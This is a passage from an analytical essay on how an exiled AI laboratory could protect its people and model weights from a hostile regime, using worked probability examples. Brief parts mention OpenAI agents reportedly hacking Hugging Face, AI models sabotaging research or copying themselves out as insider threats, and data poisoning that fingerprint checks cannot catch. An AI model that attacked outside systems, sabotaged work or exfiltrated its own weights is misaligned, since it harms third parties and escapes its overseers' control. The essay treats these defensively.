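The breach gives a reserve reason to worry about its own models as well as the regime's. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, though their first draft includes no measures specifically against this. An exile laboratory that tested a powerful agent carelessly could accidentally attack a company in its host state, and might then lose the goodwill that lets it stay.

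*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset. This was reassuring, since many developers download models from the site. A shared hosting service would be an attractive place for an intruder to tamper with models that exiles depend on.

### How cheaper attacks bring in more targets

The numbers in the next three examples are invented. They show how costs and risks combine, and aren't estimates for any real organisation.

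Suppose that an attack on one person costs $50,000 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The regime would need ten attempts for each success on average, so a success costs it $500,000. The general rule is that a target is worth attacking when

value of the target > cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success.

If a target must be worth $500,000 to justify an attack, the regime might go after the head of research and the engineer who manages the servers. Suppose AI cuts the cost of an attack to $5,000 by writing the messages, compiling the file on the target and sorting through whatever comes back. If the chance of success stays at 10 percent, a target needs to be worth only $50,000. The regime can then justify attacking the assistant who keeps the director's calendar, the recruiter who opens CVs from strangers, or a researcher's sister who knows where she lives. None of them has access to the weights,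 but each could help an attacker reach someone who does.

The regime could also spend the savings on repeated attempts against the same target. The $50,000 that used to pay for one attempt would pay for ten. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise from 10 percent to 65 percent.

Real governments don't decide this neatly. An official may have a budget he must spend, or a superior who wants results regardless of the cost. The price also leaves out the diplomatic trouble that follows if someone exposes the operation, which AI doesn't obviously reduce. And many cheap attacks could make staff more suspicious, which would lower the chance of success. The example shows only that if AI makes attacks cheaper and nothing else changes, people who were once too unimportant to attack will need protection too. A reserve would then have to pay to protect many more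 people than those with access to the weights.

### Fifty employees and a campaign against their families

Suppose the reserve has 50 employees, and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised each year through a fake login page, a bribe or a threat. If these risks are independent, the chance that nobody is compromised in a given year is 0.99 to the 50th power, or 60.5 percent. The chance that at least one person is compromised is therefore 39.5 percent, and the chance that at least two are is 8.9 percent.

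If AI raised each person's risk to 3 percent, the chance of at least one compromise would double to 78.2 percent, and the chance of at least two would grow fivefold to 44.5 percent. This would weaken rules that require two people to approve anything dangerous, such as moving a copy of the weights. The regime would still need two compromised employees whose approvals satisfy the rule, but it would be much more likely to have a pair to try.

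These calculations also assume that employees are compromised independently of one another. A campaign against relatives breaks that assumption, because a single decision by the regime can pressure many families in the same week.

Suppose instead that the regime does nothing in 19 years out of 20, and in the other year runs a campaign that threatens every employee's family at once. In that year each employee has a 20 percent chance of giving in. The average risk per person is still 1 percent a year (5 percent multiplied by 20 percent). The chance that at least one employee gives in is now only about 5 percent a year, far lower than before, but in the bad year about ten people give in. If two colleagues must jointly approve a transfer and their risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is 1 in 10,000. With a campaign one year in 20, that chance is 1 in 500,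 or 20 times higher.

A reserve could go ten years without an incident only because the regime had not yet decided to target its people, and wrongly conclude that they were safe. In practice, a reserve would face stray phishing every year and perhaps one concerted campaign in a decade.

It would help to pair people who don't share the same weakness, such as an emigrant and a colleague whose whole family lives in the host state. But this could easily make emigrants feel like suspects in an organisation they had founded. The organisation would also need enough colleagues without family in the regime's reach.

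A reserve can also make it easier for staff to report threats. The engineer Behdad Esfahbod agreed to spy when Iran's Revolutionary Guards pressed him, and later went public. An employee who reports a threat on the first day is of little use to the regime as a secret insider. She is more likely to report it if she knows she will keep her job and salary while colleagues take over her access. In the example, if half of those who would have given in reported the threat instead, the 1 in 500 would fall to 1 in 2,000.

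### How many copies of the weights?

Suppose the reserve keeps a full copy of its weights at each site. Over the life of the project, each site has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed and a 5 percent chance of leaking its copy to the regime, and these risks are all independent.

| Number of sites | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.8% |
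| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 22.6% |

Each extra site that stores the weights protects against their destruction but makes theft more likely. The first extra copies help most. A second site cuts the chance of total loss by 16 percentage points, while going from three sites to five cuts it by less than one point and raises the chance of a leak by more than eight.

The best number of sites therefore depends on what the regime wants. If it already has good models and mainly wants to destroy the reserve, a leak would do the reserve little harm, and five sites may be sensible. If the weights would give the regime something it lacks, two or three may be better. Groups that plan only for theft, which is all that RAND's security levels address, would tend to keep too few copies.

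The 0.03 percent is almost certainly too low, because sites share weaknesses. They may run the same software, depend on the same administrator or sit in countries that would all give in to the same diplomatic pressure. Even a 2 percent chance of one event destroying all five copies would make the chance of total loss more than 60 times higher than the table shows. A sixth copy would then barely reduce the risk, and the money would be better spent on making one site different from the others.

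Copies also cost money to guard and move. Under the draft standard, each set of machines that holds weights has to stay within one building, and anything too large for its restricted connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, so a courier would have to take every new version of the model to each site. Five sites would need more guards and engineers than one, and each new employee adds to the risk in the previous example.

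Some of the copies could be kept on encrypted drives in a vault, with the key stored elsewhere. A thief couldn't use a stolen drive without the key, so the chance of a leak would be much lower than 5 percent. But the regime could go after whoever holds the key, and if that person died or disappeared, the reserve might lose the use of the copy. The reserve would also need computers powerful enough to run the model, which are much harder to hide in a vault than drives.

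Keeping several copies of the weights helps engineers detect tampering, because they can compare the copies' cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in the weights. Comparing fingerprints won't reveal tampering done before the copies were made, such as poisoning the training data, because every copy would contain the same fault.

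### What if anyone can download the model?

A reserve could avoid much of this by using open-weight models. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Nobody needs to steal it, and no regime could destroy the copies on thousands of computers around the world. The reserve could then spend its security budget on protecting its people.

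This is a strong objection to heavily guarding weights that are already public, and a published model would be good enough for many purposes. But the regime could use the same model, so a reserve meant to give the exiles an advantage would need something the regime didn't have. If the exiles improved a public model, they would have to choose between guarding the improved version and publishing it. Publication can't be undone, which matters if the model could help someone build a weapon.

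Even if the reserve published every model it made, it would still have to keep secret who its contacts inside the country were and what it planned to do with its models. Exile groups already struggle to protect such secrets. The reserve would also need hardware, and staff who weren't afraid to come to work.

### Would a host state protect experts better than dissidents?

A host government might do more to protect an AI laboratory than it would to protect a satirist or a village activist, because the researchers would bring it tax revenue, military advantages or prestige. Many countries already compete for them. Nevo has proposed a national effort in the United States to reach level 5, and security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency contributed to the SL5 Task Force's work. If governments and companies pay to develop better chips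 and secure buildings, a reserve might later be able to afford them.

The police would probably also respond to calls from valuable experts, which is the best reason to expect a reserve to do better than the exile groups described above. But a host state that protects people because they are useful could want control over their work in return. It might stop them from sharing a model with people in their home country, or hand the project over as part of a trade deal. Thailand and Kenya put relations with their neighbours ahead of the exiles on their soil, and an AI laboratory would give a host state more to bargain with than a dissident would.

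Spreading sites across several host states would reduce this danger but would also mean dealing with several sets of export rules and intelligence services.

### Does AI make defence cheaper too?

Defenders can use AI too. It can read every security log, search software for flaws before an attacker finds them, and flag an employee who starts copying unusual files. A small group could never hire enough people to do this work by hand. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to monitor its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

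Stronger defences can offset a fall in the cost of attacks. If AI cuts the cost of an attack from $50,000 to $5,000, but better defences cut its chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent, a target must still be worth $500,000 to the attacker for the attack to break even. Security keys might have a similar effect against fake login pages.

Secure buildings may also become more practical. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that organisations could build very secure facilities today with proven technology, if they used them only to run finished models. This conflicts less with RAND's 2024 conclusion than it seems to, because such a facility has fixed software, few connections and little physical access. Researchers couldn't develop new models there. A reserve might keep one such site for its best finished model and do its research somewhere less secure, accepting that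 the regime might learn some of its ideas.

Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Large companies can probably keep up, since they have the best models and can repair their own systems quickly. A small reserve would depend on suppliers for both models and repairs, and might be among the last to receive a new defence.

The balance between attack and defence is also likely to differ between machines and people. AI can cheaply check a server's logs every second, but it can't protect an employee's parents in the origin state. If computer defences improved faster than attacks, the regime would have more reason to threaten employees' families instead, and a reserve that had spent nearly all its money on servers would be badly prepared for those threats.
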